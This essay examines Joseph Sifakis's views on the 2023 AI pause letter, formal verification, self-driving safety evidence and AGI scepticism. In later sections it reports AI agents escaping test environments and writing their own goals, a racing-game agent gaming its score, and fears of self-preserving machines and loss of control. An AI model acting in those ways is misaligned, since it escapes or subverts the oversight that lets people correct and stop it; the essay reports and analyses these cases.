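# Joseph Sifakis and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training

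## The open letter and what is known of Sifakis's signature

Joseph Sifakis is a Greek-French computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He has spent most of his career on methods for checking that hardware and software behave as intended. Some accounts say he signed a March 2023 open letter in which researchers and executives asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. There is little public evidence that he signed. There is better evidence of what he thought a pause was for, but it dates from two years later.

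### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter for short, is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. According to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories did not help draft it and learned of it only when they were asked to sign.

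The letter's central demand was that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

This is narrower than the word "pause" might suggest. AI research in general could continue, and products already on the market could stay there. The Future of Life Institute thought that only a handful of developers had the means to train a model more powerful than GPT-4. In response to the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute proposed using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, and pausing runs above some threshold. This could work in principle, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4,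 so outsiders could only have estimated where to put the threshold.

Laboratories and independent experts were also supposed to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, and outside experts would audit and oversee these protocols. Any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard, borrowed from criminal law, is so high that a car would not come near it. The footnote defending it cites a weaker standard, which a car does meet. It comes from the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which a system must not pose "unreasonable safety risk".

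Alongside the protocols came a list of things for developers and policymakers to build faster:

- regulators dedicated to AI, and tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic material from real
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

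The Future of Life Institute conceded that nobody could build all this in six months. It hoped that a pause would direct political will towards the longer job and give competing companies a chance to coordinate. The institute's precedent for the pause was the 1975 Asilomar conference, which followed a halt biologists had called on some recombinant DNA experiments. At the conference, scientists and government experts prohibited certain experiments and wrote rules for conducting the rest.

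### Two kinds of reason in one text

Why pause at all? The pause letter contains two rather different answers, and a reader could accept either one without the other.

One of the letter's arguments concerns machines as rivals. The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. They added that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Someone who thinks such machines are a fantasy, or centuries away, has little reason to stop a training run in 2023 because of them.

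The letter also raises concerns about the quality of the product. It describes the newest systems as "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". A black box is a system whose inner workings its builders cannot read and explain, and emergent capabilities are abilities that appear as a model grows although nobody designed them. The letter proposes redirecting research towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and trustworthy, among other qualities. It also says developers should build powerful systems only when they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. That confidence "must be well justified" and grow with the size of the possible effects. An engineer who certifies aircraft software would find these demands ordinary, and accepting them requires no view about superhuman minds.

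The two answers overlap in places. The letter complains that nobody, "not even their creators", can understand, predict or reliably control the new systems, which can be read as a warning about takeover or as a description of bad engineering practice. Its footnotes cite both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence, and a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of ever larger language models. Four AI experts voiced concern about the letter's use of their work, Reuters reported on 31 March 2023 in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

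The Future of Life Institute knew that its signatories disagreed with one another and did not mind. It replied "That's OK" to those who still thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was hype. It argued that AI systems were growing more powerful whatever people called them, and that malicious users could already do harm with them. So although Sifakis has often voiced scepticism about AGI, this is no evidence that he did not sign the letter. A signature is also little evidence of which reasons a signatory accepted.

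### Whether Sifakis signed

Sifakis was born in Heraklion, Crete, in 1946, studied electrical engineering in Athens and moved to Grenoble for computer science. He founded the Verimag laboratory there and directed it for fourteen years. In that time it worked with Airbus and Schneider Electric on tools for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people. He shared the Turing Award with Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson for model checking, an automatic way to check whether a design can reach a forbidden state. He headed Greece's National Council for Research and Technology from 2014 to 2016. In recent years he has worked on autonomous systems, especially self-driving cars. In addition to his emeritus post in France, he has held a position at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen.

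The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), and more than 1,800 two days later, according to Reuters. It had 27,565 by 5 May, when the institute made a PDF of the letter. The counter on the web version later showed 31,810.

The PDF of 5 May also lists 111 people whom the Future of Life Institute called a sample of the most prominent signatories. Sifakis is not among them. The sample covers less than half a percent of the total, so an ordinary signatory's absence would mean nothing, but a Turing laureate's means a little more. Bengio is listed first, with his Turing Award in the description, and Fortune singled out the same award when it reported his signature. Further down are assistant professors, a children's book author, two professors at Greek universities, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University,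 a leading figure in Sifakis's own field of verification. If the institute had held a genuine signature from Sifakis, one of the inventors of model checking, in early May 2023, it would have had good reason to print his name.

That is still an argument from silence. The institute did not explain how it picked the sample, and someone may have missed him among 27,000 entries. He may also have signed later, since more than 4,000 signatures arrived after the PDF. His name may appear in the full list on the institute's website.

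Even if Sifakis's name appeared in the full list, other evidence would be needed to confirm that he signed. People shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and some maliciously added the names of people who had never signed. The Future of Life Institute said that it had since improved its checks and that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine, but this assurance does not clearly cover the thousands of names lower down. The web page still has a form for adding a signature and a contact address for people listed by mistake. The best evidence would be a statement by Sifakis himself, but none from 2023 is known in English or in the Greek, French and Chinese press that has covered him over the years. One may still turn up, since he gives many interviews in several languages.

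So the signature is unconfirmed. It is not implausible either: he has spoken of a six-month pause with apparent sympathy.

### His reasons for a pause

He did so in *Right Way to AI* (2025), an interview published by Science and Technology Daily on 3 May 2025. The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry, and the English text is an edited version of a Chinese article by Zhang Xinxin of Cover News, an outlet in Chengdu. His words have been translated and edited at least once each, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single phrase.

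In the interview, Sifakis brought up petitions that urge caution about AI, including one for a six-month pause on the development of large models. The article does not name this petition, but its length and target match the pause letter, and no other well-known petition fits. He described it as "a recognition that technology is outpacing regulation" rather than opposition to AI, and said people needed time to assess the impacts and set up frameworks. Science and Technology Daily does not report that he signed. The "we" in "We need time" suggests that he agreed with the petitioners, but he could have agreed without signing.

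Sifakis's explanation of the pause letter is accurate but incomplete. The signatories did insist that they were not calling for a halt to AI development in general, and much of the letter is about regulators, audits and liability. But he does not mention its concern about nonhuman minds, which is unsurprising because elsewhere in the interview he dismissed as baseless the idea that AI will soon surpass or dominate humanity.

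One strength of his reason is that it does not depend on any forecast about AGI. If companies release systems faster than public bodies can find out how they affect people, slowing the releases, or at least the training of new models, gives those bodies a chance to catch up. But legislatures take years to pass a law, so six months would have closed little of the gap unless governments had used them unusually well. The argument also gives no reason to stop at GPT-4 in particular, because regulation was already behind the models on sale. Sifakis did not discuss either problem in the interview. By October 2026 he did not favour slowing technical progress as a solution to the safety problem, as 吴 reported in *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责* (2026), and he may never have favoured it.

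In the 2025 interview, he worried most about dependence on AI. He granted that technology makes services smoother, spares people some decisions and improves the quality of life. But he thought it also gives people fewer occasions to solve problems themselves, and that skills become obsolete when nobody uses them. He compared AI with the lever. Early humans who moved stones with levers no longer had to rely on brute strength, and that loss was bearable, but losing the ability to think and produce knowledge would be far worse. He warned that extreme dependence on AI could make people "slaves of slaves", by which he seems to have meant that they would be subservient to the machines that serve them.

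He was most specific about schools. He called it "dangerous" for students to use ChatGPT for their homework, arguing that education exists to train minds and that heavy reliance on AI stunts independent thinking, focus and creativity. He said governments should ban such tools from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. This is much blunter than anything in the pause letter, and the Science and Technology Daily interview supports it only with this general argument, citing no study of how chatbots affect pupils. The ban is also in slight tension with his view, in the same interview, that the ideal path is to combine human and artificial intelligence. He may have thought that the combination works only for people who have already learned to think without AI, which would explain why the ban stops at the end of school, but he did not say so.

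The signatories' proposed pause would have done almost nothing about this harm. ChatGPT had been on the market since November 2022, and the Future of Life Institute said explicitly that systems already on sale could stay in use. If every laboratory had stopped training on 22 March 2023, pupils could still have handed in the chatbot's essays throughout the six months. A pause could have helped only indirectly, if education ministries had used the time to decide what to allow in classrooms, which they could also have done without a pause.

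## Why Sifakis asks for guarantees and doubts AGI

Sifakis became known for a method that can show a design will never do a particular bad thing, however long it runs. Large AI models come with no such assurance. Most of his complaints about AI, and many of his doubts about AGI, stem from that lack of a guarantee.

### Model checking at a crossroads

A crossroads has two traffic lights, one for each road. Each light can be red, green or amber, so the pair has nine possible states. An engineer writes down how the lights may change: each goes from red to green to amber and back to red, only one changes at a time, and a light may turn green only while the other is red. The engineer also writes down that the two lights must never be green at the same time.

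The model checker starts with both lights red and follows every permitted change. Either light can turn green, then amber, then red again, while the other stays red. The checker reaches five of the nine possible states, finds no new ones and stops. "Both green" is not among the five, so no sequence of changes leads to it. Watching the lights for a year could show only that they were not both green during that year. If the engineer had forgotten the rule that the other light must stay red, the checker would have found a two-step path to "both green" and printed it, showing the engineer where the mistake was.

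However, the checker tests only the property the engineer specifies. Suppose the engineer loosens the rule slightly so that a light may turn green whenever the other is not green. The checker now reaches eight states and still reports, correctly, that the lights are never both green. But in two of those states, one road has a green light while the other is still on amber, with cars in the middle of the junction.

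The other difficulty is size, because each added component multiplies the number of states. Three lights have 27 combinations, nine have 19,683 and ten have 59,049. Sifakis said in *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Joseph Sifakis* (Calude, 2019) that his group's first tool could handle about 20,000 states. By that count, it could have checked nine lights but not ten. Twenty lights have about 3.5 billion combinations, even without a timer or a pedestrian button. Later tools can check larger systems because they process large sets of states in one step or work on a simplified version of the design, but a large enough system still has too many states for them. Big companies now use these tools on software as well as hardware.

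Sifakis told Calude that when he defended his thesis in 1979, the jury doubted that anyone could apply the theory, because of this state explosion. He found his first applications in communication protocols, which have few enough states to check once an engineer strips out the detail. By the mid-1990s he thought it "somehow hopeless" to develop complex systems by verification alone, and he moved to design methods that build a property in from the start. So when he asks for guarantees, he wants evidence of some kind that a system will behave as promised, rather than a model checker run on a chatbot. Airbus wanted the same sort of evidence from his laboratory for aircraft that pilots steer through software.

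### What a neural network does not supply

A guarantee like the one for the traffic lights needs a model of the system, a precise requirement and a description of the surroundings. Each took a sentence or two in the crossroads example. On industrial projects, Sifakis found that even ordinary requirements were hard to understand and formalise, and that systems mixing hardware and software were hard to model. The model, the requirement and the description are all much harder to produce for a large neural network.

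The network is a mathematical function, and anyone who has its parameters can calculate its output. But it has millions of parameters or more, and none of them is labelled with a meaning such as "the light is red", so a checker has no manageable set of states to explore. The requirement is also hard to state precisely. A driver understands "brake for pedestrians", but nobody can write down which arrangements of camera pixels count as a pedestrian. A description of the surroundings would have to cover whatever can happen in a street.

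Researchers have proved some things about neural networks, for instance that certain small ones keep giving the same answer when every pixel of an image changes slightly, but these proofs fall far short of showing that a car brakes for pedestrians. For most purposes developers have to rely on tests, which can reveal defects but cannot show that none remain. Testers of ordinary software can at least measure how much they have tested by counting the lines or branches of code that their tests have run. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says that AI systems have no comparable measure of test coverage. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents in power grids, vehicles, supercomputing and communication networks, similarly reports that evidence of robustness seldom covers rare or hostile conditions.

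In 2019 Sifakis told Calude that people trust a bridge because a theory explains why it stands, whereas nobody can explain the knowledge that a machine-learning system produces. As a systems engineer, he could not give the two kinds of knowledge the same status. His standard is stricter than the one society applies elsewhere. Regulators approve some drugs whose workings are poorly understood, because trials show that the drugs help more than they harm. The main question is whether a good enough record can replace an explanation, and self-driving cars are the best place to look for an answer.

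### The paper of September 2026

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* is Sifakis's attempt to say what a trustworthy AI agent would look like. At its centre is a long-term memory, which he calls the knowledge base. It holds the agent's goals, its abilities, the rules it must obey, its preferences, and its current picture of the world and of itself. Three modules read from this memory and write to it:

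- Perception turns camera images, sounds or text into an updated picture of the world, and checks that the picture makes sense.
- The reactive module predicts what could happen next, picks goals and plans actions.
- The proactive module looks after the agent itself. If a car's battery falls below 15%, this module lists the ways to recharge, chooses one and passes it on as a new goal.

Some goals, such as reaching a destination, only have to be achieved once, while others, such as never hitting anything, must hold at every moment. The planner has to meet both kinds of goal, so it builds a tree of possible futures in which the agent's moves alternate with everyone else's. Sifakis developed this approach with Amir Pnueli and Oded Maler in the 1990s, when they treated a controller and its environment as players in a game. The tree grows exponentially as the planner looks further ahead. Sifakis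 does not think that training by trial and error solves this problem, because it usually maximises average reward, and an agent with an excellent average may still break a safety rule in a situation it never met in training.

The design must also connect two kinds of knowledge. Neural networks are good at recognising things, but rules and plans need explicit symbols, as in "this is a stop sign, so stop before the line". An agent can search its memory by numerical similarity, which is fast but doesn't show why a particular item came up. Or it can search a graph of labelled relationships, which is precise but slows down as the graph grows and works only if the query is known in advance. Sifakis considers neither method good enough and thinks hybrids have not resolved the trade-off.

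Sifakis illustrates how small error rates compound with software that translates plain-language requests into database queries. If it gets 90% of queries right, the chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing catches them, so a system that checks its own queries could do much better.

The most unusual part of the paper is about trust. Engineers normally judge a system by its behaviour. For an AI agent, Sifakis argues, it also matters how the agent used what it knew. If an agent asserts that the Earth is flat, it may be lying or merely ignorant, and the sentence alone cannot settle which. He defines a dishonest agent as one that asserts *p* while knowing that *p* is false:

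says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

Anyone can check the first half by listening, but checking the second requires access to the agent's knowledge, which Sifakis's knowledge base would provide and current AI systems do not. For the same reason, he would not license a self-driving car just because it had passed the human driving test. Examiners assume that a human candidate understands other drivers' intentions and can judge an unforeseen situation, so they do not test for either.

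The architecture is attractive, but Sifakis calls it a theoretical model and admits that its value for safety is unproven. An obvious weakness is that the knowledge base depends on perception, which would still use neural networks. If the car fails to detect a cyclist, the planner will not account for the cyclist, however sound its reasoning.

Sifakis is also critical of the AI industry. Companies promised fully autonomous cars by 2020, and he thinks the current excitement about teams of AI agents comes more from marketing than from technical maturity. He cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. For safety-critical work, he wants no more than about one failure per 100 million hours of operation, which he says is impossible with today's AI components.

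### Self-driving cars

In October 2026 Sifakis attended the launch of a robotaxi research project by Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company, and talked to Wu about how manufacturers show that their cars are safe. Some publish enormous totals of simulated miles. He objected that these totals mean little unless one knows which situations, weather and vehicle configurations the simulation covered. For example, a billion simulated miles on a dry, empty road would not show how a car handles a wet roundabout.

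He also told 吴 that a car may perform each manoeuvre reliably and still fail when it combines them. He gave no example, but a car might pass one test for overtaking and another for leaving the motorway from a steady speed in the slow lane. If it has to exit right after overtaking, it is going fast in the wrong lane, and neither test started from those conditions. Ten manoeuvres make 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 ordered triples, so as sequences get longer there are soon too many to test.

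Sifakis also rejects the usual shortcut of testing a car on the hardest cases and assuming that it can manage the easier ones. He bases this on simulated tests of four open autopilots, which Li, Sifakis, Yan and colleagues (2024) reported in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. An autopilot that succeeded in a difficult scene could still fail in the same scene with fewer vehicles or more room. This would be very strange behavior in a human, and an examiner who relied on the shortcut would pass cars that should fail.

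What about real miles? Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *N* miles without one is then e^(−rN). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, one needs enough miles for that chance to fall to 5%:

N = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars do no worse. If one death occurred, it would need about 474 million miles. It would need nearly 1.7 billion miles without a death to show that its cars' death rate is 82% lower than the human one. These figures hold only if the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive later, and nobody can assume that about simulated miles without knowing their coverage.

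Sifakis's own target is much more demanding. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per 100 million hours takes about 300 million hours without a failure, or 9 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. If "failure" means a fatal crash, human drivers have about thirty times as many as the target allows. The target is reasonable for aircraft, but a regulator who required it for cars would keep out vehicles that save lives.

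There is now good evidence that some self-driving cars do. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million real driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 270 million miles is plenty for comparing injury crashes, but a little less than the calculation above requires for deaths.

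This is a serious problem for the view that, without coverage criteria, nobody can say when a car is safe enough. A car in ordinary service meets situations about as often as they occur, so its record is a fair sample of the roads it serves, whether or not anyone has a theory of those roads. Waymo's results also fit poorly with Sifakis's remark that today's agents fail when they face the unpredictability of the physical world. In November 2026 Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

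But the sample covers only the roads and conditions where the cars have driven, and the software changes over time. It also counts only the outcomes the analysts chose. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered an area closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so the incidents would not have worsened the injury statistics. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

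Three weeks earlier, Sifakis had complained to 吴 about much the same kind of failure. He said that robotaxis need not only to avoid collisions but also to have the "social intelligence" to deal with other road users, including police cars and ambulances. In his September paper, he had already cited a fleet of autonomous cars that blocked an intersection for hours even though each car was following its own program correctly.

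On the city streets where Waymo's cars operate, they injure far fewer people than human drivers would. That record answers one of Sifakis's questions but leaves another open, because regulators can't use it to predict how the cars will respond to an unusual roadblock. A list of tested situations would help with that, even if it never amounted to a proof.

### What he means by intelligence

Sifakis doubts AGI for the same reason he asks for guarantees. He told Science and Technology Daily in 2025 that AI was still in its "infancy", and he opened his September 2026 paper with the same judgement. He means that engineers have the building blocks of intelligent systems but lack the principles for putting them together reliably. The many impressive results since 2025 are compatible with this judgement, because a system can be extremely capable even when nobody knows how to guarantee what it will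 do.

Sifakis regards AGI largely as a buzzword that technology companies coined, and says it is hard to define because nobody knows where AI is heading. He uses the Oxford dictionary's definition of intelligence as the ability to learn, understand and think rationally about the world. He told Science and Technology Daily that people stand out because they integrate and coordinate many tasks, although a machine may outperform them at any single one.

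In his conversation with Calude, Sifakis contrasted the self-driving car with a thermostat, which has one simple goal, and with a chess program, whose goals and surroundings are perfectly clear even though the planning is very hard. A car has to reach another city, stay on course and avoid a collision in the next second, and these goals can conflict. It also has to understand its surroundings and interact smoothly with people. Sifakis calls a system autonomous when it can take over a human's role in a complex organisation. He had already written in *Autonomous Systems* (2018) that machine learning could meet "only a small portion" of what such systems need.

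Despite the buzzword remark, Sifakis does have a test for machines that approach human intelligence: people must be able to reliably build systems that replace humans in their tasks. This is a better test than an exam score because it requires sustained work in a messy setting, but the result depends on how reliable the systems must be. Human drivers would also fail a standard of one failure per 100 million hours. If the systems only have to do the job at least as safely as a person, Waymo's cars come close for one job in some cities.

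Sifakis's argument against the main rival view is weaker. Many AI companies expect that larger models with more data and computing power will learn to reason. Sifakis calls this a "technically unfounded gamble" and a business strategy presented as science, and his only reference for the first charge is a personal communication. His points about coverage and proof show that nobody can vouch for a scaled-up model, but they don't show that it will be unable to reason.

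### From guarantees to a pause

In 2025, the reason Sifakis gave for a pause was that regulation lagged behind technology. He did not mention proofs, test coverage or failure rates, so attributing his sympathy for a pause to his engineering work is an inference.

Sifakis told Calude in September 2019, three and a half years before the pause letter, that the trouble with using machine learning extensively was that "we cannot have guarantees". The signatories' demand for well-justified confidence in powerful systems would therefore have sounded familiar to him.

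The inference fails for the letter's central demand, the halt to training. In 2026 Sifakis concluded that nobody should deploy a system where trust is essential until someone can verify that it deserves the trust. His rule would let a laboratory train as much as it liked, but it would keep an unverified model out of an operating theatre however long ago its training ended. A six-month pause would not have produced the missing guarantees either. In 2018 Sifakis complained that engineers lacked a rigorous common framework for autonomous systems, and eight years later he was still waiting for the coverage criteria.

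## How his reasons differ from the fear of losing control

A halt to training makes most sense to people who think a model could be dangerous before anyone uses it. They fear loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Some of the best-known people behind the pause letter have this fear, but Sifakis does not.

### The case for alarm

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, explained the fear of losing control six months after the letter, in Albergotti's interview *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023). He thought that learning human language and common knowledge might have been the biggest obstacle to AGI, and that GPT-4 had overcome it. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so he thought AI needs so much hardware only because its software is still bad. Once machines do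 AI research better than people, they can improve the software themselves, and their abilities should grow very quickly. For the last step, Tegmark relied on Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should expect to lose control to machines that outsmart them. Tegmark said that after that, "it's not our planet as much as it's the machines' planet".

If he is right, checking a product before it goes on sale may be too late. Tegmark compared AI with research on an airborne flu that kills 90% of the people who catch it. Governments regulate that work in the laboratory, before anything is sold.

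The step from Turing is the weakest. Being able to outsmart people does not by itself give a machine a reason to take over, and Tegmark defended the step by saying that nobody had convincingly refuted Turing. But Tegmark doesn't have to be certain, because even a fairly small probability of extinction could justify delaying a handful of training runs by six months.

Yoshua Bengio, whose work at the Université de Montréal helped found modern deep learning, had more mixed reasons. *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, his 2023 blog post, is mostly about political manipulation, the concentration of power and companies abandoning good habits under commercial pressure. He said it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. But he also saw no guarantee against someone soon building autonomous systems whose behaviour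 deviates from human goals. Sifakis complains about missing guarantees too, though he usually means a guarantee that a particular product will do its job.

Bengio has since become more worried about the machines themselves. In 2026 he told a World Economic Forum podcast that AI systems have "goals that we did not put in", and compared training them to raising a tiger cub without knowing what the adult will be like. In May he warned that hyperintelligent machines intent on preserving themselves could put humanity at risk of extinction within ten years, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (2026). In January he had told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution, but in September he told AFP (2026) "We're losing control". These statements are consistent,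 because a solution helps only if the companies use it in time.

### What other signatories wanted

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has also long worried about losing control of AI. Yet when he explained the letter, in an interview that Sharma (2025) introduced, he said the pause was needed "so that, in a sense, regulation can catch up". Sifakis gave much the same reason in 2025, though his fears are very different from Russell's.

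Holger Hoos, an AI researcher in Germany, had reasons closer to those of Sifakis. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he said the pause was meant for understanding the weaknesses of current systems and working out what rules were needed. He was concerned about product safety. He said engineers already use AI to check that chips and software work properly, and that any code AI writes must be as free of errors as possible. He also wanted Europe to spend about 10 billion euros on a public AI centre, so that two American companies would not control the technology. Padhraic Smyth of the University of California, Irvine, told Murray that he had signed because researchers were "far from a full understanding of the limitations and dangers" of these models.

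*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives some evidence of how common such reasons were among early signatories. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT to ask why they had signed. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, and they spoke to 21 people. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of getting a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios in the letter. The signatories wanted to give companies an excuse for caution, push regulators to act, or get the public's attention.

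Some of the answers resembled Sifakis's reasons. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, said, "All of this is just bad engineering." Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), observed that civil engineers do not build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it. Moshe Vardi, from Sifakis's field, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but valued it as a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. By contrast, James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough to stop.

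Only about a quarter of the people emailed contributed, and the sample leaned towards MIT, so these proportions cannot be generalised to all the signatories. But the answers make it plausible that an engineer with no fear of a machine takeover would sign. Sifakis is not among the contributors whom Struckman and Kupiec thank by name. A few contributors stayed anonymous, so he could be one of them, but nothing suggests it.

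### Can a sceptic ask for a pause?

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was spending that year at OpenAI working on AI safety, found signatories of this kind deeply confusing. In his 2023 blog post *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked them whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, radio or aeroplanes, why the pause should last six months, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and whether they had been ridiculing GPT until a week earlier.

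The last question poses a dilemma. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, a smarter GPT-5 should be safer, and laboratories ought to train it as fast as they can. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too smart, the sceptics should admit it. Aaronson found the most alarmed people more consistent. They think AI could become to us what we are to orangutans, which answers the first question and makes the fourth easy. He did not share their confidence, because he saw too many gaps in the story leading from a training run to everyone's death.

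The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru also criticised the letter, which had cited their paper on large language models to support a claim about "human-competitive intelligence". Gebru wrote on Twitter that the paper argued the opposite, and Bender called the letter "dripping with AI hype", as the Mail & Guardian reported. In a statement with their co-authors Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In their view, the harms come from people and corporations that deploy automated systems, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to the summary in DAIR's *Statement from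 the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

Tegmark told Reuters that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence that cited them, which is a poor answer to an author who rejects that sentence.

Sifakis is not known to have replied to any of these critics. The following reply is a reconstruction from his other views.

He could begin with the dilemma, which treats danger as a matter of how clever a model is. An engineer would look at how much people rely on it:

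expected harm = number of uses × failures per use × harm per failure

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one out of every 100 decisions, and people use it for 1,000 decisions. It will make ten mistakes. If a better model errs once in 1,000 decisions and people therefore trust it with 100,000, it will make 100 mistakes. People may also check the better model less and use it where mistakes do more harm. So GPT-5 could be smarter than GPT-4 and do more damage while still being far from AGI. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI and a signatory, similarly wrote that large models "can be very dangerous without achieving AGI or sentience", as ForkLog reported.

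Sifakis could also answer Aaronson's historical question. Nobody asked for proof that a printing press was safe, but a press does not do safety-critical work. Societies do demand evidence for aircraft and medicines, and Sifakis could ask for the same when AI takes on a comparable job. That also answers the question of when to resume, because work on a particular use could restart once an independent assessor had good evidence for it.

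This is a coherent reason to restrict the use of AI, but it doesn't justify stopping training without a further argument. The best one is that in March 2023 companies were turning new models into products within months and no regulator could stop an unsafe release, so blocking training was a crude substitute for blocking releases. That argument still doesn't explain why six months would be enough.

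The reply also doesn't answer most of Bender and Gebru's complaint. Sifakis shares their dislike of hype and their focus on the people who deploy AI. By supporting the letter, he would have lent his name to talk of "nonhuman minds" that he considers baseless. He could say, like Vardi, that the public warning was worth the bad lines, but that is a political judgement, and Bender and Gebru reached the opposite one.

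### How near is general ability?

In 2023 Tegmark thought AGI was quite likely very close, although he would not give a date of his own. In October 2026 Sifakis still thought full autonomy was far away. At a conference on 20 October he said that AI agents are good at breaking things, such as by finding counterexamples and security holes, but bad at building things, and that they fail at managing a business or coping with real life, as 蒋 reported in *图灵奖得主斯发基斯：AI自我演化叙事的背后，是公司利益与责任规避* (2026). He argued that today's agents work in controlled environments and cannot understand the real world or make safe decisions in it. The next day he told 吴 that groups of agents may outdo unaided humans at finding weaknesses in complex digital infrastructure.

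There is some logic to this, because a burglar needs only one open window, while the builder has to secure all of them. Similarly, in model checking, a single path to "both green" refutes a design, but a proof has to cover every reachable state.

Measurements of software work go against him. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. Its researchers time human experts on each task and then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, as they explain in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In simplified form:

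P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

According to a METR researcher's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours in early 2026. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, so the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the researcher felt that even the new forecasts had been much too conservative. METR has also reported that the AI abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Much of software engineering is building, so agents that were weak at building should not be doing this well.

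Sifakis would probably answer that these tasks are a controlled setting. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* likewise objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic. That answer is fair, but it would replace the original distinction with one between tidy and messy settings, and an agent can build things in either. Waymo also provides half a million rides a week outside the laboratory.

Sifakis has a better defence in the 50% threshold, because agents can be far more capable than he allows and still be far too unreliable for an operating theatre. A model with a five-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. If β were 1, it would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about three minutes, and even that success rate is useless to someone who wants one failure per 100 million hours.

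But unreliability does little to reassure people who fear loss of control, because escaping a test environment is a breaking task, and an agent that fails at it half the time may get another try. According to 蒋, Sifakis acknowledged at the conference that agents sometimes escape from test environments and can even write their own goals. If they are as good at breaking as he says, he has less reason to be relaxed about the controlled environments he relies on.

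### The system's aims or the people who deploy it

Bengio thinks much of the danger comes from machines having goals that nobody gave them. Sifakis blames people who deploy systems they cannot verify, and he regards much of the talk about self-evolving machines as a way for companies to escape responsibility.

The two explanations can be hard to tell apart. Struckman and Kupiec give the example of an AI that has to maximise its score in a racing game. It may drive in circles, collecting coins that keep reappearing, and never finish the course. Barto told them that people who set such an objective do not know beforehand what the best way to meet it will be. Bengio could point to an aim that nobody intended, since nobody wanted the car to go in circles. But people chose the score, and Sifakis could call it a badly written requirement, like the rule at the crossroads that let one light turn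 green while the other was still on amber.

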